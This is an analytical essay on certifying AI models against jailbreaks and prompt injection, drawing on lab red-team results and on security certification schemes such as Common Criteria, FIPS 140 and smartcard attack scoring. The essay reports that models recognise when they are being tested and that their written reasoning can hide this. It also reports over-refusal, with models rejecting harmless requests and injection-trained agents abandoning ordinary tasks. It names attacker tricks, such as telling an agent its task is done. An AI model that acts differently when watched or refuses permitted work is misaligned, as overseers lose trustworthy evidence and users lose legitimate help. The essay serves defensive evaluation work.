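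OpenAI has also tested dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. GPT-Red sent them 16,600 malicious emails in 100 simulated runs, and none succeeded. In a second test, it revised its emails in response to the agent's behaviour, and all 2,638 attempts failed. Those attempts came from 100 chains of revisions. If the chains were independent of each other but the attempts within each chain were not, the true success rate per chain could still be as high as about 3%. Human testers found weaknesses, but exploiting most of them required elaborate preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

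Anthropic's results also depend on the test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. An outside review, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. It criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between two earlier models on other tests of agent safety.

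Recent figures for Google's and SpaceXAI's models come from outside testers, Gray Swan and FAR.AI. In March 2026, VentureBeat compared what developers disclose about prompt injection and found that neither Google nor OpenAI published success rates for repeated attempts. OpenAI now publishes them for Astra.

### Four reasons why a score can rise

For Astra's release, OpenAI built a new fixed set of jailbreaks that attacking models had written to beat earlier GPT models. Without the public product's protective filters, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks about high-risk biology, and Astra refused 97.3%. A jump like this could reflect real improvement, training on similar attacks, a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, or the model recognizing that it is being tested. Each of these would produce a different pattern of results if testers changed the prompts or the setting.

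| Why the score rose | New attacks of equal difficulty | Harmless requests written like attacks | The same attacks in realistic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Still blocks them | Answers | Still blocks them |
| Training on the test or near copies | Blocks fewer | Answers | Still blocks them |
| Refusing the form of an attack | Blocks familiar forms, misses new ones | Refuses | Still blocks them |
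| Recognising the test | Blocks them if they look like a test | Answers | Blocks fewer |

Several of these can happen at once, so testers need all three checks.

There is fairly good evidence that Astra really improved. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Even if all of Astra's failures in high-risk biology were in that half, it would still have refused 94.6% of those prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused at most 11.6%. So Astra must have learned more than how to recognise the attackers it trained against.

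The comparison is still biased towards Astra, because the attackers were trying to beat its predecessors. When Jain and colleagues tried successful attacks again on other models, only 12% of the trials succeeded. An unrelated model no more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore block 88% of the attacks designed to beat GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a test in which attackers responded to each model's answers over several turns, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

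Training on a test is easiest to detect with questions that did not exist when the model was trained. OpenAI tests hacking skill this way. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, which uses older software flaws, but at most 5.5% on an internal version with recently disclosed ones. OpenAI believes that exposure to the older flaws may have inflated the first score. The newer flaws may also be harder, which testers can check by running both sets on a model trained on neither. If that model scores about the same on both, training is the likely reason for GPT-6 Sol's gap.

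A gain can also be limited to one collection of prompts. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on IH-Challenge, a collection of conflicts between instructions. The model's score for avoiding needless refusals rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on harmless prompts from the same collection, but fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on TensorTrust, a different collection.

To find out whether a model reacts to a request's form rather than its content, testers can put a harmless request into a jailbreak. If a model refuses to explain how to bake bread when the request comes as a coded message from a fictional villain, its refusals of coded requests for explosives are weak evidence that it detects the danger. Refusing based on form could explain the results of some of the systems that did better under attack in MLCommons' test. OpenAI similarly warns that some of the gains of GPT-6 Luna, its fastest model, may come from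 refusing more requests of every kind.

In one experiment in the *PIPETTE* study, training Llama 3.1 8B on prompt injections cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40.21% to about 16%. The researchers suggest that agents trained this way may learn to abandon a task whenever the text they read contains anything that sounds like a command.

Test recognition is the hardest to detect. OpenAI reran real coding tasks in simulation and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. It found such signs in 2.56% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.76% for GPT-6 Sol and 8.83% for Astra, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task on which any of the three had shown suspicion, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 36% when all tasks were included. Voiced suspicion therefore did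 not explain that improvement, although the experiment covered misbehaviour during coding, not jailbreaks.

A model can also recognise a test without its written reasoning showing it. Astra controls its written reasoning far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told the models how to write their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. Testers will therefore learn more from comparing a model's behaviour across settings than from reading its reasoning. For example, they can plant the same injection in an obviously artificial inbox and in a copy of a real one.

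### When more attacks are the same attack

The number of attacks in a test is a poor measure of how much it covers. *PIPETTE* ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training, counting only the most successful attack. They repeated this with a second training method and with Llama 3.1 8B.

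| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger collection was weaker. The study compared two training sets, so this doesn't show that training itself made agents easier to hijack. The evidence is also thin, because three of the differences are only one or two tasks out of 40, and even the largest, 19 tasks against 11, could be due to chance. For Llama, the two collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks.

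The researchers suggest that the attackers kept rewording the same few tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model identify the strategies in each collection of attacks and rate from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained attacks from a third source. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run.

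When the team rewarded the attacker for finding new strategies, the ratings rose to about 0.60 and 0.77. Agents trained on those attacks resisted injections well, but the team had also changed the training method, so that result alone does not show how much the variety of attacks helped.

The same problem could affect a regulator that replaces its test every year. If the new attacks only reword the old ones, the new test will measure nothing new, and a model trained on last year's test will pass it too.

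### What the remedies cost

Keeping a test's prompts secret stops outsiders from checking whether the attacks are varied, and it protects the test less the more the test is used. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, testers have to send the secret prompts there, and the developer can record them unless a contract or technical arrangement prevents it.

Repeated submissions weaken a secret test even if no prompt leaks. Suppose a model blocks 98.5% of the attacks a tester might draw, but must block at least 99% of a sample of 1,000 to pass. The model has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 20 equally robust versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 90%. A regulator using a secret test should therefore limit the number of submissions.

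Contests bring in a wider range of attackers, and the prizes can be modest, as when Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000. But once the organisers turn the winning attacks into a fixed benchmark, it becomes less informative over time, like any other. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives single-attempt attack success rates on one such Gray Swan benchmark of about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. A regulator would need to keep running contests for the results to stay informative.

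Automated attackers are not necessarily cheaper. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours to run the model under test. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost $300,000, not including the cost of running the attackers.

Pairing harmful prompts with similar harmless ones shows whether a model passes by refusing too much. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards in place and found that Astra refused 82.9% of harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but answered 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. If a service received 1,000 such harmless requests for every harmful one, Astra would refuse about 220 more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol for each additional harmful request it refused. That may be worthwhile for biological weapons but not for a homework tutor, so the pass mark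 for harmless requests has to depend on the severity of the harm being prevented.

Developers can also train on harmless prompts once they know them, as the IH-Challenge scores suggest. In the same experiment, the model's win rate against an older model, o1, in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66. A test for needless refusals can miss this kind of drop in answer quality.

### How a 99% mark can change its meaning

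Replacing the attacks on a schedule keeps the test current, but scores from different years can't be compared directly. Suppose a regulator requires models to block 99% of 1,000 attacks, so a model may miss ten. The regulator also tests a reference model that never changes.

| | 2026 attacks | 2027 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the reference model | 30 | 150 |
| Misses allowed by the 99% mark | 10 | 10 |
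| Allowed misses as a share of the reference model's | One third | One fifteenth |
| Missed by an unchanged product | 8 (passes) | 40 (fails) |

The pass mark is 99% in both years, but relative to the reference model it is five times as strict in 2027. The product missed 27% as many attacks as the reference model in both years, so it did not get worse by that measure. To keep the mark's original meaning, the regulator would have to lower it to 95%, which allows 50 misses, and the product would pass.

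Whether the mark should be lowered to 95% depends on the purpose of the standard. If the purpose is to keep out products that are much weaker than their competitors, a 95% mark still does that, at least until the reference model becomes obsolete. If buyers need protection from the attacks of 2027, the product now misses 4% of them instead of 0.8%, and lowering the mark would hide the increase. Publishing results on both test sets would let buyers see both changes.

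### When a fixed test becomes a moving standard

How often a regulator should replace the attacks depends on how quickly attackers change their methods. Suppose that half of the methods in use give way to new ones every h months. After t months, a test that was fully up to date at the start covers this share of current attacks:

2^(−t/h)

If h is six months, the coverage under different schedules would be as follows.

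| Attacks replaced every | Coverage just before replacement | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% | 54% |
| 6 months | 50% | 72% |
| 3 months | 71% | 85% |
| 1 month | 89% | 94% |

Nobody has measured h, and the six-month figure is only an illustration. Testers could estimate h using FAR.AI's list of 67 jailbreak components. Each quarter, they would check what share of newly successful jailbreaks use only components already on the list. If the share stays near 100%, attackers are recombining old ideas and the test can keep its meaning for years. If the share halves in six months, an annual test is too infrequent.

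Cost limits how often the regulator can replace the test. In the example based on Kaplow's analysis, a test recovered its cost after ten models. If each new edition costs as much as the first and 40 models need testing each year, at most four editions a year can recover their cost. Replacing only the attacks should cost less and allow more frequent updates.

The test remains a fixed threshold for any product that has to pass only once, even if the attacks change often. It starts to work like a moving standard when products already on sale must pass each new edition and new editions arrive more often than developers replace their models. A developer then cannot know before release whether its model will comply for as long as it is on the market. It has to prepare for attacks that nobody has written yet, much as it would under a duty of reasonable care, although the regulator still decides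 compliance by counting blocked attacks.

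## What security certification has and has not delivered

Governments and industries have certified the security of ordinary technology for decades, with mixed results. Evaluators have removed many faults before products went on sale, and organisations with a certificate for basic precautions make fewer insurance claims. But evaluators have also missed serious flaws for years, even when experts attacked the product as part of the evaluation, and a certificate may cover a version or configuration that few customers run.

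### How a product gets a certificate

Common Criteria is the main international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, from firewalls to the chips in passports. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates, and the US government requires certification for products it buys for national security systems. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, explains the procedure from experience as an evaluator. For a firewall, it would go as follows:

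1. The vendor writes a claims document, called the Security Target. It specifies which parts of the firewall the certificate will cover and which security functions they provide, usually following a published template for that type of product.
2. The vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. Evaluators set up the firewall using the vendor's own instructions, test the claimed functions and look for vulnerabilities.
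3. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and, if satisfied, issues a certificate for that version of the firewall in that configuration.

Certification takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Many countries grade evaluations by assurance level, from 1 to 7, and higher levels require more evidence and testing. A separate scale, from 1 to 5, grades the search for vulnerabilities. In a typical US evaluation, evaluators check public sources for known weaknesses and test whether an attacker with limited time and standard equipment could exploit them. At level 5 of the vulnerability scale, evaluators try to break the product as a highly capable attacker would.

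Three other schemes have left useful evidence.

| Scheme | What it certifies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version of a product in one configuration | A private laboratory, then a national authority |
| FIPS 140 | A cryptographic module, the hardware or software that encrypts data and keeps the keys | A private laboratory, then a joint US and Canadian programme |
| PCI DSS | An organisation that handles payment card data | An assessor, once a year |
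| Cyber Essentials | An organisation's basic defences against common attacks | The organisation itself, with outside verification; independent testers at the higher level |

FIPS 140 is the closest of the four to a fixed threshold. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the programme with Canada's cybersecurity agency, and laboratories check each module against a list of testable requirements. An encryption algorithm's output is either right or wrong, so the test result is hard to dispute.

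### Faults found before the certificate

The FIPS 140 laboratories have found flaws in many of the cryptographic modules they test. According to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002), 80 of 164 modules had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management, and 88 of 332 algorithms had security flaws. NIST's *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* (2011) reported that 61% of modules had security flaws, which vendors corrected during testing. NIST concluded that without the programme, the federal government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography.

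That conclusion comes from the agency in charge, and it assumes that vendors would not have found the flaws themselves before selling the modules. The percentages also count minor and serious flaws alike. Still, they are good evidence that laboratories caught real mistakes and that vendors fixed them.

The share of submitted modules with flaws did not fall between 2002 and 2011. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the share would probably have fallen if vendors had learned to build better modules. Vendors may have relied on the laboratories to find their mistakes, or newcomers may have kept making the same mistakes as earlier vendors. In either case, the benefit of certification depended on testing each new module.

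Vendors can fix faults during evaluation, but studies of products already on sale miss this benefit because those faults never reach public vulnerability lists. A low number of known flaws in certified products could therefore mean that evaluation works, or only that nobody has looked hard for more since.

### Vulnerabilities in certified products

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, collected all 5,356 certificates on the official Common Criteria website and tried to match them to the US National Vulnerability Database, a public record of known flaws. Their software compared the vendor, product name and version, and found matching product entries for 684 certificates, or 13%. In a manual check of 100 of these, 89% of the matches were correct. The study found at least one known vulnerability in 362 certified products.

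About 59% of the vulnerabilities were disclosed after the product received its certificate. This does not prove that the evaluators were careless, because researchers keep finding flaws in any widely used product, and evaluators cannot find unpublished flaws by searching public sources.

The other 41% were already public on the certification date, which could be more embarrassing. Some of these products may have included a fix, but vendors do not have to publish which patches a certified version contains. In at least one case, the vendor did not fix three such vulnerabilities until three years after certification.

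The team then tested whether products with more demanding evaluations had fewer flaws. The rank correlation between a product's assurance level and its number of vulnerabilities was practically zero (−0.02). The correlation with the average severity of those vulnerabilities was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have less serious flaws. Requirements for independent testing, test coverage and vulnerability assessment had slightly stronger correlations with severity, from −0.29 to −0.34.

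If the extra scrutiny caused the difference, it mainly prevented the worst flaws. The effect would be modest, since a correlation of −0.28 means assurance level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how products rank on severity. The difference may also arise because vendors that pay for a high level are more careful to begin with or sell simpler products.

The study has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it cannot show whether certification reduces vulnerabilities. It also counts only known flaws, and a popular firewall attracts more researchers than an obscure one. The matching missed products without an entry in the database, and some flaws never get an entry either, so the true number of affected products is probably higher than 362. On the other hand, the software also counted flaws in parts of a product that the vendor had left out of the evaluation.

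Janovsky and colleagues also had to exclude smartcards from this analysis, because their industry rarely reports flaws to the database. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities in all certified smartcards. This is a serious gap in the correlations, because smartcards and similar security chips undergo the most demanding evaluations.

### What expert attackers missed

In a top-level chip evaluation, specialists with access to the source code use laboratory equipment to try to extract secrets from the chip. Such evaluations missed two flaws in chips made by the German company Infineon.

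**ROCA**

In 2017, researchers disclosed that an Infineon software library generated weak keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. The flaw, called ROCA, let an attacker calculate a person's private key from the public key, which people share freely. Chips with high-level security certificates used the library, including the chips in Estonia's national identity cards, which citizens also used to vote online.

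The certificates did not help Estonia learn quickly that its cards were vulnerable. A warning went to all EU countries on 20 June 2017, but it named two other products and a company that had built on Infineon's chips. Estonia's cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty library. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government did not receive the information until early September, shortly before local elections. The researchers' software later linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA, the flaw in the library, and found 119 more that refer to those 16.

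**EUCLEAK**

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, revealed a second flaw in Infineon's library. It affects ECDSA, a common method of signing digital messages. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and anyone who learns k can calculate the private key d:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

h is a number computed from the message and N is a fixed public number, so k is the only secret on the right-hand side. The chip had to calculate the inverse of k, and the time this took varied with the numbers involved. Roche held a probe above the chip, recorded its electromagnetic signal and worked out k from the timing.

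He used this to copy the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in securely. His equipment cost about €40,000, but he was confident that a €10,000 set would have been enough. An attacker would need a few minutes with the opened device, about a day of computing and, for many accounts, the victim's password.

The flaw had existed for 14 years, during which the chips and the faulty part of the library went through about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. These evaluations were not independent. Many covered successive versions of the same chip, the German authority issued nearly all the certificates, and evaluators may have relied on earlier results, so the 80 evaluations probably amounted to far fewer separate searches. If they had been independent, their failure to find the flaw would have shown, with 95% confidence, that each had less than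 about a 3.7% chance of finding it.

Roche had advantages that an evaluator with a deadline lacks. He worked on the problem on and off for two years, and at one point gave up. He also practised on a cheap smartcard with a similar chip, which he could load with keys he already knew.

A court applying a standard of reasonable care might well excuse Infineon for most of those 14 years. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm, and he quotes a 2020 paper that still described it as safe. But he was surprised that such a sensitive calculation did not take a constant amount of time. A simple design rule that the duration of a calculation must never depend on a secret would have prevented the flaw before anyone knew how to exploit it.

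The two cases show that a product can pass repeated expert attacks and still contain a serious flaw, so a certificate is weak evidence that a product has none. They don't prove that top-level evaluations are worthless. The public sees only the failures, because nobody has published how many flaws evaluators found in these chips before they went on sale. Roche himself advises people to keep using affected security keys, because going without one would expose them to phishing, a far more common attack.

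### The evaluated product and the product in use

A certified product can also disappoint customers without having any hidden flaw, because the certificate covers less than they assume. Patel sorts the failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine types, drawing on public documents and on work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, but does not estimate how common each type is.

Some failures begin with the claims document. A vendor can exclude a heavily used feature from the evaluation, or declare that another system checks passwords, and the evaluators then assume that it does. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluators assumed its local network was safe from attackers, so they probably never tested the camera's network connection, where many attacks would start.

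Other failures are mismatches between the document and the product. A vendor may claim twelve encryption options because someone copied the list from an older model, while the evaluator finds only nine. Testing catches this kind of mistake well but is less good at covering functions that are hard to reach. Evaluators can easily test how a device answers connections from their own computers, but may have to improvise when the device has to start the connection. Buyers cannot tell from the certificate which functions the laboratory tested thoroughly.

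The largest mismatch between the certified configuration and the one in use often appears after the sale. Vendors tend to describe the certified configuration in a separate manual, and administrators can run a product for years without knowing the manual exists. Even those who follow it may later turn on an outdated encryption option for one old client and forget to turn it off. The certificate stays valid on paper even when the device is no longer in its certified configuration. Patel suggests that every device have a command that shows whether it still is.

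### Who chooses the laboratory

The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that decides whether its product passes. Janovsky and colleagues argue that this gives laboratories a reason to certify products that should fail.

Suppose one accredited laboratory spends 60 days looking for vulnerabilities and another spends 20. A buyer sees the same certificate either way. A vendor that chooses the second laboratory gets to market sooner and has fewer flaws to fix, so the more thorough laboratory loses business.

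A laboratory paid by a vendor does not lose that client by finding a flaw the client can fix, because the product still passes in the end. This may explain why such laboratories found flaws in most FIPS 140 modules despite the pressure to be lenient. That pressure is probably strongest in the open-ended search for unknown flaws, where no rule can prescribe how long to keep looking and nobody may ever know what a laboratory missed by stopping early.

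Patel gives the example of a certified terminal for entering card PINs, which researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire. The evaluators missed a cheap attack, but the example doesn't show that payment was the reason. A regulator could measure the effect of payment by having a second laboratory, not chosen by the vendor, re-evaluate a random sample of certified products.

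### Staying certified or installing the patch

A certificate covers one version of a product, so a customer who installs a security patch may no longer be running the certified version. A customer who is required to use a certified version may have to keep one with a known flaw. If a vendor issues a patch every month and approval takes six months, even the newest certified version is about six patches behind.

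Common Criteria lets vendors make small changes to a certified product without a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates for products found to have a vulnerability after certification. In one, the vendor left the vulnerable feature in the product and only changed the instructions to keep it switched off. In several others, the vendor argued that the vulnerability lay outside the evaluated part of the product, and gave its reasons in a report that is not public.

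The EUCLEAK attack shows how slowly a fix can reach customers. Roche informed Infineon in April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by late July. When Roche's firm, NinjaLab, published the attack in September, the patch had not yet passed certification, according to its paper *EUCLEAK*. Most of the chips already in use cannot receive the patch. Yubico, which makes YubiKeys, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own. It released the new version 17 days after Roche's report, but only newly made keys have it.

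FIPS 140 has a similar problem. NIST (2025) called the validation process heavily manual and too slow to keep pace with technology, and NIST (2026) acknowledged that reviewers had struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. The agency is now trying to automate parts of the process.

### Do certified organisations suffer less harm?

**Cyber Essentials**

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014. The government's security experts had examined attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable, but their techniques were not especially advanced. Each attack would have been stopped by one or more of five basic measures: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over user accounts and protection against malware.

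Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance. The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. The UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT) makes a more careful comparison in its *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy.

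Organisations with the same insurance policy can still differ in how careful they are. Suppose careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones a 6% chance. If every certified organisation is careful, but only one in five of the others is, the annual claim rate will be 1% for certified organisations and 5% for the rest. The certified group's rate would then be 80% lower even if certification had no effect.

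DSIT's survey gives some reason to doubt that certification itself reduces claims. Certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the five measures anyway, although the evaluation warns that they may be overconfident. An insurer can use the certificate in either case, because it identifies customers who make fewer claims, but a government that wants to reduce harm needs to know whether certification made them safer. It could compare claims before and after certification among organisations that sought it mainly because a government contract required it, which were 35% of those surveyed. This would be better evidence, because those organisations did not volunteer.

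The scheme has also reached few organisations. The Record reported in 2024 that just over 31,000 held a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible.

**PCI DSS**

The main card brands set up the PCI DSS security standard to reduce fraud, and its 12 requirements include protecting stored card data and testing security regularly. IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals, reported on a study by Verizon, a telecoms company that also assesses compliance and investigates breaches. In the study, organisations that had suffered a breach were 50% less likely than average to have achieved or maintained compliance.

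Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) covers nearly 300 card data breaches that the company investigated between 2010 and 2016. None of the breached organisations was fully compliant at the time. By comparison, 11.1% of the companies that Verizon assessed in 2012, the lowest year in the report, were fully compliant at their interim check. At that rate, about 33 of the breached organisations would have been fully compliant.

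But investigators who arrive after a theft know that something went wrong and have reason to search for the missing safeguard, while a routine assessment typically lasts a week or two. Some of the companies that Verizon counted as compliant might therefore have failed an equally thorough investigation. The comparison for the requirement to protect stored card data has the same weakness, though the gap is large. Of the organisations investigated after a breach, 80.1% did not meet that requirement, compared with 23% of companies at their interim check in 2016.

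Many companies also stop complying soon after they pass. Verizon (2015) found that only 29% were still fully compliant less than a year after validation, and by 2017 nearly half still lapsed within a year. A company that passed in January, lapsed in March and suffered a breach in June would therefore count as non-compliant in Verizon's figures, although it had passed its latest assessment. This matters for any law that protects certified companies from liability, because the favourable breach data describe only companies that were still complying at the time, not all those that had passed.

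### What carries over to AI models

Certification has worked best for faults that evaluators could list in advance and check one by one. A fixed test of known jailbreaks can catch such faults in AI models, and the FIPS 140 record suggests that many developers would find and fix at least one before they passed. Cyber Essentials is also encouraging, because even capable attackers often use ordinary methods when these still work.

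Resistance to new attacks is much harder to certify. An evaluator can test all twelve encryption options on a firewall but cannot list every way of phrasing a jailbreak. Patel considers it unclear what a security requirement for a machine-learning component should state. Most of adversarial robustness therefore falls under the open-ended search for unknown flaws, the part of certification with the weakest record.

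The incentive problem is much the same in AI, where a developer that picks and pays its own red team also has a reason to prefer a quick search. Testers have their own interests too. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems among the top ten priorities in AI security. The paper discloses that such protocols could bring more business to a company that employs three of its authors.

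Products built on a shared model face a risk much like ROCA. A universal jailbreak for one popular model could affect thousands of applications, and a hospital may not know which model its supplier uses. A public register linking each certified application to its model and version would let warnings reach affected users faster than the ROCA warning reached Estonia.

When an AI model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can update it for every customer at once, so no customer has to choose between the certified version and the safer one. Anthropic had a classifier against the jailbreak of Fable 5 ready within 18 days of the government's order, while many of the chips vulnerable to EUCLEAK will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. Open-weight models are more like the chips, because the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

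Frequent updates make a certificate go out of date sooner. If a model changes every week and an evaluation takes six months, the certificate will describe a version from about 26 updates ago. Patel suggests two possible answers: certify the process that produces new versions and spot-check some of them, or certify a stable core and let the rest change. Under either, a certificate would mean less than it does now, and no scheme has yet made either work. An AI developer could rerun an automated test on every version, since one run can cost a few thousand dollars, but could not repeat weeks of attacks by experts for each weekly update.

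Evaluators missed the flaw in Infineon's chips for 14 years, but Gleave estimates that a determined expert can break the best-protected AI systems in weeks. An evaluator with the time and budget of a top-level chip evaluation would probably break every AI model it examined, so the verdict would have to depend on how much effort the attack took.

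## Standards that rate attacker effort or require a safe design

Smartcard evaluators assume that an attacker with enough skill, time and equipment can break any chip. They therefore score each attack by the effort it takes, and a product passes if every practical attack they find takes enough effort. A regulator could judge jailbreaks the same way. For agents, it could also require a design that limits the damage when an attack succeeds.

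### How evaluators score an attack on a smartcard

The EU certifies smartcards under its own version of Common Criteria. The scoring rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Evaluators score each attack twice, because inventing an attack is usually harder than copying it. The first score covers finding the attack and showing that it works, and the second covers repeating it on another card by following the inventor's instructions. Each row of the table lists the points in the same order as the levels.

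| What the attack requires | Points for finding it | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour, a day, a week or a month; over a month; over four months | 0, 1, 2, 3; 5; 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6; 8; 10 |
| Expertise: layman, proficient, expert, experts in several fields | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the product: public, restricted, sensitive, critical, known to only a few people | 0, 2, 4, 6, 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, not practical |
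| Access: fewer than 10, 30 or 100 cards; more than 100 | 0, 1, 2; 3 | 0, 2, 4; 6 |
| Equipment: none, standard, specialised, bespoke, several bespoke kinds | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Special test cards: not needed, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 5, 9 | Not allowed |

The evaluators add the two scores, and the easiest attack they found determines the product's rating.

| Strength of attacker the product resists | Lowest total that earns the rating |
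|---|---|
| High | 31 points |
| Moderate | 25 points |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21 points |
| Basic | 16 points |
| No rating | Any total below 16 |

A product that needs the top rating fails if evaluators find a practical attack worth 30 points or fewer. An attack that would take too long to be useful counts as High regardless of its other points. If evaluators need a general time limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the time before issuers replace a generation of cards.

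An attack can take a long time to invent and still score too low for a smart card to pass. In *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, the certification consultant Slegers (2017) scored an attack that took an expert more than six months to find with specialised equipment. Finding it earned at least 13 points. If another expert could repeat it within a day, that added as few as 11 points, and the card would fail with a total of 24.

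Evaluators can score an attack as taking six months without spending six months on it. ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip, after which the laboratory estimates how long the full attack would take. The developer can challenge the estimate, and if the developer and the laboratory cannot agree, the certification body decides.

The point values are conventions rather than measurements of difficulty. An attack gets two extra points if finding it takes more than a month instead of slightly less, and another two if finding it requires information that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. Nobody can show that these two obstacles are equally hard to overcome. The scale is still useful if laboratories apply it consistently, because products then have to meet the same requirement.

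### How known attacks lose points

A new attack earns points for the time and skill spent inventing it until certification bodies decide that it is mature. After that, the same attack on the same card scores lower because the work of inventing it no longer counts. ENISA based its rules on the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which has a certification body choose the date when an attack counts as mature and a group of smartcard experts align that decision across countries.

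Evaluators also have to consider a catalogue of known attack types, which chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies jointly compile. The catalogue grows as attackers learn new methods. Its public version contains only outlines, and the certification bodies hold the details. ENISA encourages laboratories to look for attacks outside the catalogue too.

An existing certificate does not lapse as soon as an attack matures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), certificates normally last at most five years. The holder can request a review when fewer than nine months remain, when something relevant to security has changed, or when it wants to confirm that the product resists current attacks. To reassess an unchanged product against new threats, the laboratory that tested it before focuses on the vulnerability analysis and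 reuses any results that still apply.

Reusing results saves money but can carry over an old oversight, as probably happened with EUCLEAK. A company also has little reason to request a review that could make it lose its certificate. A scheme for AI would work better if the regulator could order a review and assign it to a different laboratory.

### A jailbreak on the same scale

Suppose an expert spends three weeks on the public version of a chatbot and finds a universal jailbreak for questions about chemical weapons. She uses only published information, and the developer closes 12 of her accounts along the way. Anyone can then paste her prompt into a new account and get answers in ten minutes. The table, which is illustrative and not a proposed standard, applies ENISA's points to this case, with closed accounts in place of cards.

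| What the attack requires | Finding it | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 3 | Ten minutes | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access | 12 closed accounts | 1 | One account | 0 |
| Equipment | Ordinary computer | 1 | Ordinary computer | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | | 2 |

With 12 points, the chatbot gets no rating. Suppose finding the jailbreak had taken experts in several fields more than four months, more than 100 accounts and several kinds of bespoke equipment. If a layman could still repeat it in minutes, the score would be only 25, too low for a High rating.

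Much of a smartcard's protection comes from the difficulty of repeating an attack, since each thief needs a stolen card and often a laboratory. A jailbreak prompt can be copied with no effort, so an AI scheme would need its own thresholds, and probably a separate minimum for the effort needed to find a jailbreak.

Developers can make a jailbreak harder to repeat by blocking it quickly. In an example from ENISA, a card issuer deactivates a card's keys within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week to extract them is not practical. Similarly, evaluators could treat a jailbreak as impractical if the attacker needs several days of answers and the developer reliably blocks new jailbreaks within hours. They would need evidence of how fast the developer notices misuse, which a test of the model alone cannot supply.

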